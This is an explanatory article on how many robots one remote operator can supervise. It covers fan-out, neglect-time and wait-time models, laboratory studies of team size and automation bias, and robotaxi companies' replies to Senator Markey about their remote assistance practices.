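# How Many Robots Can One Person Supervise? Operator-to-Robot Ratios and Their Limits

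## What does it mean for one person to supervise many robots?

In remote supervision, people at a distance watch, advise or control robots that otherwise run on their own software. Robotaxis, pavement delivery robots and some robot arms depend on it. The software handles most situations, and a person deals with the rest, such as a closed road or an object that the cameras cannot classify. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, treat this help as a way to run driverless services now, even though driving software cannot yet handle every situation that a human driver can. Here, "operator" means the person who watches or helps from a distance, and "company" means the business that runs the robots.

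Companies want each operator to cover more than one robot. They express this as an operator-to-robot ratio, written 1:N, where N is the number of robots per operator. The same control room can have a different N depending on which operators and robots the company counts. It may count every operator on its payroll, everyone on shift, or only those who answer requests. It may count its whole fleet or only the robots working at that moment.

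### Watching, answering and controlling

Operators watch several robots continuously, answer requests as they come in, or control one robot directly. These jobs differ enough to make a single operator-to-robot ratio misleading.

*Attune* (2026), a study of how remote monitors direct their attention, reports that continuous watching, or remote monitoring, is common with pavement delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and robots in places too hazardous for people. The operator watches video and status data for signs of trouble, and may not be able to do more than that. Under the definition in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), a remote monitor cannot take over any part of the driving. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) have a "fleet manager" watch the whole fleet and hand driving problems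 to a remote operator, who works on one vehicle at a time. They separate the roles because understanding one vehicle's situation takes up the attention needed to oversee the fleet, though they say one person might switch between the two in a small fleet.

In remote assistance, an operator answers requests from robots and does not have to watch the robots for problems. When a robot's software detects that it is stuck or unsure, it sends a help request, a signal that it needs an operator's answer or action. The operator supplies a fact, approves a plan or suggests a path, and the robot's software carries out the movement. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its operators to remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions that US Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026, compares these operators to the dispatchers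 who advise human truck drivers. It adds that if nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

In teleoperation, the operator directly controls the robot's motion. When the robot is a vehicle, this is usually called remote driving. Shi and colleagues count uninterrupted monitoring as part of remote driving, since the operator has taken over collision avoidance. They distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by how the vehicle processes the operator's input, regardless of the control room's equipment. Suppose a car stops for a shadow that its software has classified as an obstacle, and an operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to direct the car over it. This is remote driving if the input goes directly to the steering and brakes, but remote assistance if the software treats the input as information about the shadow and then plans the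 car's movement itself.

Some assistance takes nearly as much attention as driving. Shi and colleagues say an operator must keep monitoring a car when their advice sends it where its software would not have gone alone, such as through a space where it had detected an object, because the software may no longer avoid collisions reliably. A quick question then occupies the operator for the whole manoeuvre.

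How many robots one person can supervise depends on what the supervision involves. A person controlling robots directly can handle only one at a time. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) defines a measure of how much of a person's time a robot takes, and a teleoperated robot, like an ordinary car, takes nearly all of it. For a person who watches robots, the limit is how many scenes they can follow and still notice when one goes wrong. An operator who only answers requests might cover a hundred robots if each rarely needed help, but five would overwhelm the same operator if each sent a request every minute and an answer took fifteen seconds. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reviewed simulations in which one operator handled from one to twelve unmanned aircraft, at various levels of autonomy.

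Some sites combine monitoring with direct control. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots, but one watches the robots from the floor while the other controls individual robots through a virtual-reality interface, so the 1:6 ratio doesn't mean that each person supervises six robots.

### Neglect time, interaction time and wait time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without an operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle. Its neglect time runs from receiving the instruction to stopping. For a robotaxi, neglect time is roughly the time it drives between help requests.

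Interaction time is how long an operator spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell include the time it takes to work out what is wrong, solve the problem and send the solution. Even an operator who answers a yes-or-no question with one click has to look at the street first. Researchers use neglect time and interaction time to estimate how many robots one operator can handle at once, which they call fan-out.

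Wait time is how long a robot that needs help waits before an operator begins to help it. Cummings and Mitchell trace it to two causes. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two robots need help at once, one has to wait. The operator may also take time to notice that a robot needs help. Help requests remove much of this second delay, provided that the robot's software detects the problem. Response time is wait time plus the time the operator takes to help, and it is the delay that a passenger in a stopped car experiences.

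### One help request at Waymo

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, replied to Markey on 17 February 2026. In the letter, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes how a request travels from the car to an operator and back.

A Waymo car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. McNamara says that the software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard, and that it keeps control of the driving while it waits for a reply. Waymo's system matches each request with a free operator who is certified for that kind of task. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and a harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle.

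The operator reviews the scene and enters an answer. According to McNamara, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". This includes the signal delay, which has a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The vast majority of requests need no answer because the car's software resolves the situation first. When advice arrives, the software can reject it or delay acting on it. McNamara points to a video in which a car holds off on taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

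The operator then returns to what Waymo calls the "work assignment pool" and takes the next request. With this kind of pooling, any free operator can answer any robot. A ratio for such a company is an average over the whole pool, because no operator has a fixed set of cars.

Waymo and Koopman disagree about how much the advice steers the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the service to phoning a friend, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that the operators are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

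An incident in Austin, Texas, gives Koopman's view some support. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An operator in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, cites the case as a reason to doubt their assurances that cars ignore dangerous advice. The software can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but it has much less information for checking an answer about something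 it could not identify.

Requests also vary widely in length. Waymo keeps its most complex cases for a US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, an operator called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. That must have taken far longer than a question about a bus, and a few such cases can tie up people who would seem to be free judging by the average.

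### Tesla's last resort

Tesla's operators also work from a queue of help requests. In Tesla's reply to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, policy director Karen Steakley writes that operators connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them. They can do more than Waymo's operators. They can change the car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and reboot its systems.

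If all of that fails, a Tesla operator may drive the car. The operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Steakley calls this a last resort for rare cases. Waymo has no equivalent in regular use. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

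Steakley argues for direct control because it lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes such a delay. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way. It is uncertain whether remote driving would have been quicker there, but it does require more operators, because someone who is driving one car cannot help any other.

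### What a quoted ratio describes

A company that announces a ratio could mean how many robots one person can supervise, how many it assigns to each operator on an ordinary day, or how many one person can supervise safely on a bad day. These numbers can be very different, so the main question about any published figure is which one it is. Outsiders have little to check the figure against. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their operators intervene.

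Measurements of workload tend to suggest that one person can supervise many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed single robots on four object-handling tasks and recorded how long a person had to step in. In the task that needed the least help, the robot worked on its own for 2,472 seconds and a person intervened for 21 seconds. At that rate of intervention, ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% of the time, and the figure for the other tasks rises to as much as 31%. This share, called the operator's utilisation, is estimated from robots working one at a time. It seems to leave room for many more robots, but *Reverse to Advance* warns that such averages set no limit on how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

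Staffing figures show how many operators a company thinks it needs, not how many robots each operator could handle. Waymo plans its shifts from records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. Its letter reports about 70 operators on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Both figures predate its growth to the 15 US cities reported in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo judged this staffing sufficient for the demand it expected in early 2026.

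Demand for operators does not always match what the company expected. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent what the company called a "concentrated spike" of requests, The Spokesman-Review reported. These requests were correlated, meaning that they arrived together because one event affected many robots. During such a spike, cars can end up waiting for help even at a ratio that leaves operators free for most of an ordinary afternoon. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, plans for this by varying its ratio. According to its reply to Markey, it tracks how busy its operators are throughout the day, and if the load grows too heavy it brings in more operators, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

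## How is the number of robots per person calculated?

In the standard calculation, researchers work out what share of an operator's time one robot takes up, and then how many identical robots would take up all of it. Olsen and Goodrich published the formula in 2003. Others have since corrected it to account for things it left out, such as waiting and human misjudgement.

### From attention demand to fan-out

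A supervised robot goes through a repeating cycle. The operator helps it for the interaction time (IT), and then it works alone for the neglect time (NT). Olsen and Goodrich call the operator's share of this cycle "robot attention demand":

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The rest of the cycle, 1 − attention demand, is the operator's free time. If one robot demands a tenth of an operator's attention, ten such robots demand all of it, so fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

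fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of an operator's time. The full cycle lasts 31.5 minutes, so attention demand is 1.5/31.5, or about 4.8%. Fan-out is the inverse, 31.5/1.5 = 21 robots. While the first robot works alone for 30 minutes, the operator has time to attend to 20 others for 1.5 minutes each, and the "+ 1" is the first robot.

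With 21 robots, this operator's utilisation is 100%, which works only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo say the operator must also leave each robot as soon as it is working well enough, return as soon as its performance falls to the minimum, and never get distracted. They call this a severe limitation, because operators rarely behave that way. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) also object that fan-out assumes ideal conditions, and so leaves out false alarms. If each robot in the example also sent one needless request per cycle, and dismissing it took 30 seconds, fan-out would drop from 21 to 16.

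The formula gives a very large fan-out when robots seldom need help. With the single-robot timings in *Reverse to Advance*, it gives about 33 robots per person for the most demanding task and about 119 for the least demanding.

Neglect time also depends on the minimum performance that someone chooses to accept. In Olsen and Goodrich's account, a neglected robot usually becomes less effective over time, and its neglect time ends when it falls below that minimum. A lower minimum therefore gives the same robots a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out. They point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the robot in the example might run for 60 minutes between interactions, which raises fan-out to 41. But the operator gains almost nothing, because 41 robots at half speed cover about as much ground as 21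 at full speed.

### Activity time, and a test with 18 robots

In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replaced neglect time with something they could measure more reliably. They had first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people left robots alone in practice. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end, well before the robots got stuck. People also gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones.

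Activity time (AT) runs from an operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. It differs from neglect time because a robot can be active while its operator is still watching or steering it. Olsen and Wood write the relationship as AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is close to 1. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0. Their version of fan-out is:

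fan-out = AT / IT

When O is 1, this is the same as the 2003 formula, and the example still gives 21 robots. When O is 0, it gives 20, so the overlap never changes the answer by more than one robot. How activity time is measured matters much more. It comes from watching people use the robots, so it already includes their early interventions and distrust.

Olsen and Wood considered two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to keep adding robots until the team stops getting more done, but this needs many trials at each team size. They chose the other, which is to give each person more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. Each participant had 18 robots to search simulated mazes for 10 hidden targets. Some of the first volunteers took their payment without trying very hard, so the experimenters switched to eight-person races with cash prizes.

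The races used three kinds of robot. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get past it, and planning robots could see a short distance ahead and choose a route. The table shows how many of the 18 robots were active on average.

| Robot | Dense obstacles (35%) | Sparser obstacles (22%) | Dense obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
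| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

If the formula is right, better robots should raise activity time and fan-out in the same proportion, because the interface, and therefore the interaction time, has not changed. This roughly held in the races on the full-size display. Olsen and Wood divided activity time by fan-out to calculate "interaction effort", which did not differ significantly between the three kinds of robot. Interaction effort was 25% to 46% higher on the smaller display, where people had to scroll around the maze. But Olsen and Wood never measured interaction time directly, so these results are better evidence that the formula is self-consistent than that it can predict fan-out in advance.

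In a fourth race, each interaction took about 40% more effort with four or five active robots than with one or two, which is a problem for large teams. As the bouncing robots' speed increased fivefold, the average number active fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the computed effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood think people spent less effort on choosing a robot and working out its situation when fewer robots were active.

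Interaction time therefore seems to grow with the size of the team, so a time measured with one robot is too low for a team of twenty. If each additional robot in the 30-minute example added three seconds to every interaction, an interaction would take just over two minutes with 14 robots, and a fifteenth robot would be too many. Olsen and Goodrich had suspected this, and thought that the effort of understanding each robot's situation was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots.

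### Teams of different robots

The basic formula works only for identical robots. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extends it to mixed teams and gives a way to estimate both times without assembling a whole team.

In their main experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software blocked access to it for a set time between 5 and 60 seconds, while the student steered a second robot or did arithmetic. This let Crandall and colleagues plot how a robot's performance fell during neglect and how quickly it recovered once the student returned. After 30 seconds, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, had nearly or completely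 stopped making progress.

With a neglect time and an interaction time for each robot, they could test whether a mixed team is feasible. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others:

NT of each robot ≥ sum of the ITs of all the other robots

For identical robots, this test gives the same answer as fan-out. In a mixed team, the robot with the shortest neglect time sets the limit. A robot arm added to the running example might work alone for 5 minutes and then need 1 minute of help. Three of the original robots need 4.5 minutes of help in total, which fits into the arm's 5 minutes. Four need 6 minutes and fail the test, so adding the arm lowers the operator's limit from 21 robots to four, including the arm.

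The test is stricter than necessary because, in the test, the operator visits all the other robots before returning to the arm. An operator could instead help three of the original robots, return to the arm, and then help the next three. With 15 original robots, each round would take 5.5 minutes, and every robot would get its turn within 27.5 minutes, which is less than its 30-minute neglect time. So a team that fails the test may still be workable with a better order of visits, though the operator would have almost no slack.

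Crandall and colleagues also tested their predictions with people. They measured individual robots with 13 participants, used the results to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, and then had 24 other participants run those teams. Predicted and actual times were close in simple mazes. In the most complicated mazes, teams with less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Participants had reduced their workload by parking robots in different parts of the maze and using whichever was nearest when a goal appeared. The calculation assumes that robots do independent jobs, but here one robot could do another's. Similarly, a robotaxi company can send a different car to a waiting passenger, but this doesn't help a passenger who is already inside a stopped car.

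### Adding wait time

None of these formulas has a term for a robot that needs help and isn't getting it. Cummings and Mitchell added one. Their wait time (WT), which covers both queueing and lost awareness of a robot's problem, goes into the formula alongside interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the running example, an average wait of 30 seconds lowers fan-out from 21 to 16. A wait of 1.5 minutes, as long as the interaction itself, lowers it to 11.

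Cummings and Mitchell applied the correction to a simulation of identical unmanned aircraft flying independent missions. Including wait time lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and operators' loss of awareness caused most of the waiting. The prediction fell by 36% even when the aircraft were highly automated and acted unless the operator objected. Reductions of 67% and 36% would cut the example's 21 robots to about 7 and 13, respectively.

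The correction counts a minute that a robot spends waiting the same as a minute that the operator spends helping it. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep robots working, but it isn't strictly a measure of the operator's capacity. A waiting robot takes none of the operator's time, and the operator is busy with another robot whose interaction time the formula already counts. Wait time also depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is meant to calculate, because adding robots lengthens the queue. To decide whether one person can supervise twenty robots, a company has to measure the wait with twenty or predict it from a model of the queue, because a wait measured with five would be too short.

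### Is fan-out too high or too low?

Wait time makes fan-out look too optimistic, but *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau, 2007), research from Carnegie Mellon University, found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as fan-out. Mau argues that fan-out describes an ideal average case, whereas real tasks vary in length and frequency, and an operator can take advantage of the variation.

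In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau and Dolan simulated one operator supervising 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 units. Each robot needed help once, at a random moment in that period, and they counted how many robots the operator finished helping before the period ended. They compared first come, first served with their own scheduling rule, which favours short tasks. The benchmark was neglect time divided by interaction time (NT/IT), which is the fan-out formula without its "+ 1".

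| Average interaction times | NT/IT | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 for all tasks | 12 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| 5, 25 and 45 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 5, 85 and 165 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.5 |

When all the tasks were about the same length, the order of service made little difference. When they varied widely, the rule let the operator help about three times as many robots as the formula predicted. With first come, first served, the operator helped slightly fewer robots than predicted in every row, so these results don't show that fan-out is a minimum regardless of order.

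The gain also depends on counting every robot helped equally, whether its problem takes 5 time units to fix or 165. Putting off the long problems therefore raises the count without reducing the work. Mau and Dolan acknowledge that long tasks may wait a very long time. If the operator keeps putting them off, the robots that need the most help stay out of action, and the company owns more robots without having more in use. The simulation also replaced the human operator with a simulated one that followed the schedule exactly, and it gave the robots each problem's repair time in advance.

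Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the calculation with human participants and found that the two most common models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved. They attributed this to neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In their model, how long the robot can actually work alone sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

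In the running example, a wrong estimate in either direction reduces the number of robots working. Suppose the robots can work unattended for 30 minutes but the operator trusts them for only 15. The operator then returns to each robot twice as often as necessary and can keep only 11 going. If the operator instead trusts them for 60 minutes, each robot stops after 30 minutes and stands idle for the next 30, so in a team of 21 only about 11 are working at any moment.

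*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room built to measure this kind of misjudgement. A player directs identical robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. The player deals with one robot at a time and, before moving on to another, estimates how long it will work alone. The player has no continuous view of all the robots, only projected paths and countdown timers based on those estimates. Every second, the software records how many robots are active, and that count is the measured fan-out.

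Further experiments have supported the new model. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the model was again more accurate than the two older ones in a new test environment with more uncertainty. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same across three experiments and extended the model to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands allow larger teams, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

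The Carnegie Mellon and Perkins results can both be right because they measure different things under different assumptions. Mau and Dolan counted the robots that an error-free operator finished helping when every robot signaled its own problem. Perkins and colleagues measured how many robots real people kept working when they had to judge how long each could be left alone. The lower figure is the better guide when operators assign tasks or decide which robot to check next.

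It is less clear how far the Perkins correction applies to remote assistance for robotaxis. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson deliberately avoided a game in which the human responds to robots that get stuck, but that is close to what Waymo's operators do. Waymo's cars send a request when they need help, so operators don't have to guess when that will be. As long as the software detects its own problems, the operators' misjudgements matter less, and the main weakness of a fan-out estimate is its assumption that requests arrive one at a time, just as the operator becomes free.

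## What happens to people's performance as robots are added?

People's performance declines gradually as robots are added, rather than failing suddenly at the single number given by fan-out. In experiments, as teams get larger, total output stops growing, each robot spends more time idle, and the operator's decisions get worse. These effects can start at different team sizes. A company that counts only finished jobs may not notice idle robots or bad decisions.

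### Output levels off while waiting grows

In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through an unfamiliar maze. In each eight-minute session, participants sent robots to objects and then out through an exit. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a video image. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

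In Crandall and Cummings's study, participants with two robots collected just under eight objects per session. That number rose with four robots and again with six, but not with eight. Teams of six and eight also left more robots behind than smaller teams, so the researchers put the best team size at between four and six.

They also measured the average times for each robot. The last two columns of the table follow from those times.

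| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Share of robot's time spent waiting | Operator's utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 s | 22 s | 9 s | 18% | 74% |
| 4 | 17 s | 37 s | 27 s | 33% | 84% |
| 6 | 16 s | 45 s | 45 s | 43% | 90% |
| 8 | 16 s | 52 s | 68 s | 50% | 93% |

With six robots, the operator had almost no spare time, so the last two robots mostly added to the time robots spent waiting. In teams of four, robots were already idle a third of the time, but output was still rising at that team size.

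Interactions got slightly shorter as teams grew, whereas in Olsen and Wood's races they took more effort. The display may explain the difference, because it showed which robots had finished a task, found an object or needed to leave. Participants took about 1.7 seconds to switch robots at every team size.

The fan-out formulas don't reliably predict the best team size from these timings. The basic formula gives between two and just over four robots, depending on which team's timings are used. With wait time added, it gives fewer than two for every team, although people did best with four to six.

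*Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) found that in a simulated search-and-rescue task, a team's total output rose between four and eight robots but fell between eight and twelve. As teams grew, output per robot fell and the operator's workload rose. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of eight to twelve robots under direct human control. Because they tested only teams of four, eight and twelve, the best size could be anywhere from five to eleven.

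In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) separated the two parts of this job. Some participants steered the robots and searched the camera images for victims, while others only had to explore as wide an area as possible. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) later concluded in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that navigation was the limiting factor on the number of robots. They recommended automating it and leaving people to identify the victims.

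Robotaxis navigate on their own most of the time, so the limit of 8 to 12 robots doesn't apply to operators who only answer the cars' requests for help. But an operator who has to suggest a path around an obstacle is doing some of the navigation.

### Where the range of 12 to 16 comes from

Whetten and colleagues put the upper end of fan-out in practice at 12 to 16 robots per operator, a range that others often quote. They cite a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, but the largest team in the review's table has 12 robots.

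The team sizes in that table depended heavily on what the software did. Operators managed one or two aircraft when they had to do much of the navigation or decision-making themselves. They managed four or five when the software helped with navigation and proposed actions for them to approve. They managed 8 to 12 only with more automation, such as software that acted unless the operator objected.

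The figure of 12 comes from an experiment with Tomahawk missiles, which flew themselves while operators redirected them to new targets. The missiles travel fast and don't come back, so operators have little time or fuel to do more than choose targets. Forty-two US Navy personnel handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. If the 16 in the quoted range comes from this experiment, it is the number at which people's performance declined.

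The missile results also suggested that performance drops significantly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. That threshold doesn't fit the maze experiment, where people collected more objects with four robots than with two, even though they were already busy more than 70% of the time with two.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues caution that the numbers in their review are hard to compare or use for predictions, because most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The review also describes a model that penalized missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would be best with two to four aircraft and significantly worse beyond about five.

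### Worse decisions

Few of these experiments measured how good operators' decisions were. Crandall and Cummings timed how long participants took to find each city, and faster participants tended to score higher. But they didn't compare each choice of robot with the best one available, which they said would often be difficult to work out. The robots left in the maze are an indirect sign of poor choices, since an operator could have sent them out earlier.

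Counting the victims that operators find can miss differences in how accurately they mark the victims' locations. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues, 2009), operators had teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots and saw either live video or still panoramas. The two groups found equal numbers of victims, but those with live video marked the locations more accurately. The display caused this difference, so it doesn't show that larger teams cause more errors.

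Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap that comes closer to remote assistance. Operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft. The aircraft proposed plans, and operators could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually right, operators got into the habit of accepting them, and the aircraft attacked more objects that were not targets when the level of automation was higher. Dunlap's final design had a limit of four aircraft.

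Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. It is a particular concern for large robot teams because the software that makes them possible also gives operators more recommendations to trust. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had confusing displays, too little training and about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision.

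Requiring operators to approve the software's actions can keep them more involved. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four aircraft, operators performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action than when they could only veto it. But every approval takes time, so with more aircraft, a company may have to choose between overloading operators with approvals and letting the software act before operators check its actions.

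### Missed faults and interruptions

In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (2023), Dahiya, Cai and colleagues measured another kind of error, failing to notice that a robot has gone wrong. At the University of Waterloo, 39 people watched recorded video from either four or nine robots driving around a building. At random times a robot stopped, went in circles or turned from side to side, and the participant had to select it and report the fault.

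With four robots, most participants reported more than 70% of the faults. With nine, they reported a smaller share and took longer.

Each participant did three two-minute sessions. One had no interruptions. In the other two, notifications interrupted participants, who had to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot in one session and retype a message to a colleague in the other. Both kinds of interruption increased workload, the messages more than the questions, but neither significantly changed how many faults people reported or how quickly they reported them.

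That result probably understates the harm from interruptions. If a robot failed while a participant was busy with another, the software started timing the failure only when the participant returned to monitoring. A real robot would have been stuck the whole time. Dahiya and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the result. They also note that the faults in their study were visible in a robot's current behaviour, so participants had little to remember.

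Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite an average of 161 seconds for a real intervention by remote driving, and doubt that an operator could keep monitoring other vehicles during one. At the fault rate in the Waterloo videos, the other eight robots in a team of nine would develop about a dozen faults in that time. Dahiya and colleagues suggest giving monitoring and fault correction to different people, and Wolf and colleagues similarly propose a separate fleet manager and remote operator.

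A sudden change in the number of robots can also affect accuracy. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 34 participants in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number suddenly rose by eight or more, compared with clips where it stayed the same. After a small decrease, people often felt busier than if the number had been low all along. An operator who takes over a colleague's robots could face a similar jump. However, Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring and that their task didn't include solving a robot's problem.

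### Two operators and spare capacity

If one operator is overloaded, a company can add a second. Whetten and colleagues tested this with 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, who used simulated robots to find explosives. Some had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. Others also had eight minesweeping robots, for a total of 14. A simulated commander regularly asked them questions about the environment.

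Pairs of operators found more bombs and mines than people working alone, but far fewer than twice as many. With six robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes and pairs found about 7. With 14 robots, people working alone found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5. Whetten and colleagues think the difference in mines found was small because most of the mines were near the entrances to buildings and the rest were harder to find.

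Adding a second operator improved the mine results very little. But in the 14-robot task, each member of a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions than a person working alone and felt 27% less time pressure. Three-quarters of those working alone thought they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better.

Dividing the work by type also helped. In many pairs, one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. Pairs that split the minesweepers more unevenly found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. There was no such pattern for bombs.

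The experiment showed that pairs had spare capacity, but the evidence that spare capacity improves output comes from a simulation without human participants. Whetten and colleagues modelled robots that each needed 10% of an operator's time, which gives a fan-out of ten. Total output was highest when the operator used only half that capacity, so five robots got more done than ten. Two simulated operators with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% penalty for communication.

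This result depends on the model's assumption that a robot's performance starts to fall as soon as the operator leaves, so an early return improves it. That assumption may fit a search robot that drifts off course, but a robotaxi driving normally gains nothing from an operator's attention. Spare operator capacity helps robotaxis mainly because someone is free when the next request arrives.

### One person underground, and a swarm of a hundred

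Field trials show whether one person can supervise a team of robots outside the laboratory. In the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, robots searched tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects. Only one person per team could interact with the robots during a run. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* that some teams relied heavily on this person to coordinate the robots, while their own team, MARBLE, concentrated on autonomy.

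MARBLE's robots shared maps and chose where to explore, even beyond radio range. The supervisor could stop a robot, call it back or give it a destination. Software combined reports of the same object from different robots, and the supervisor could check the images and correct the object's type or location before submitting it for points. Wang, Hsu and colleagues recommended a similar division of work, with software handling navigation and a person identifying objects. The competition didn't test the same supervisor with smaller and larger teams, so it doesn't establish a limit on team size.

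DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much larger groups at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one commander completed missions with 100 robots of different kinds. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only "for a few minutes at a time", Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Mission completion doesn't measure how good the commander's decisions were during those minutes.

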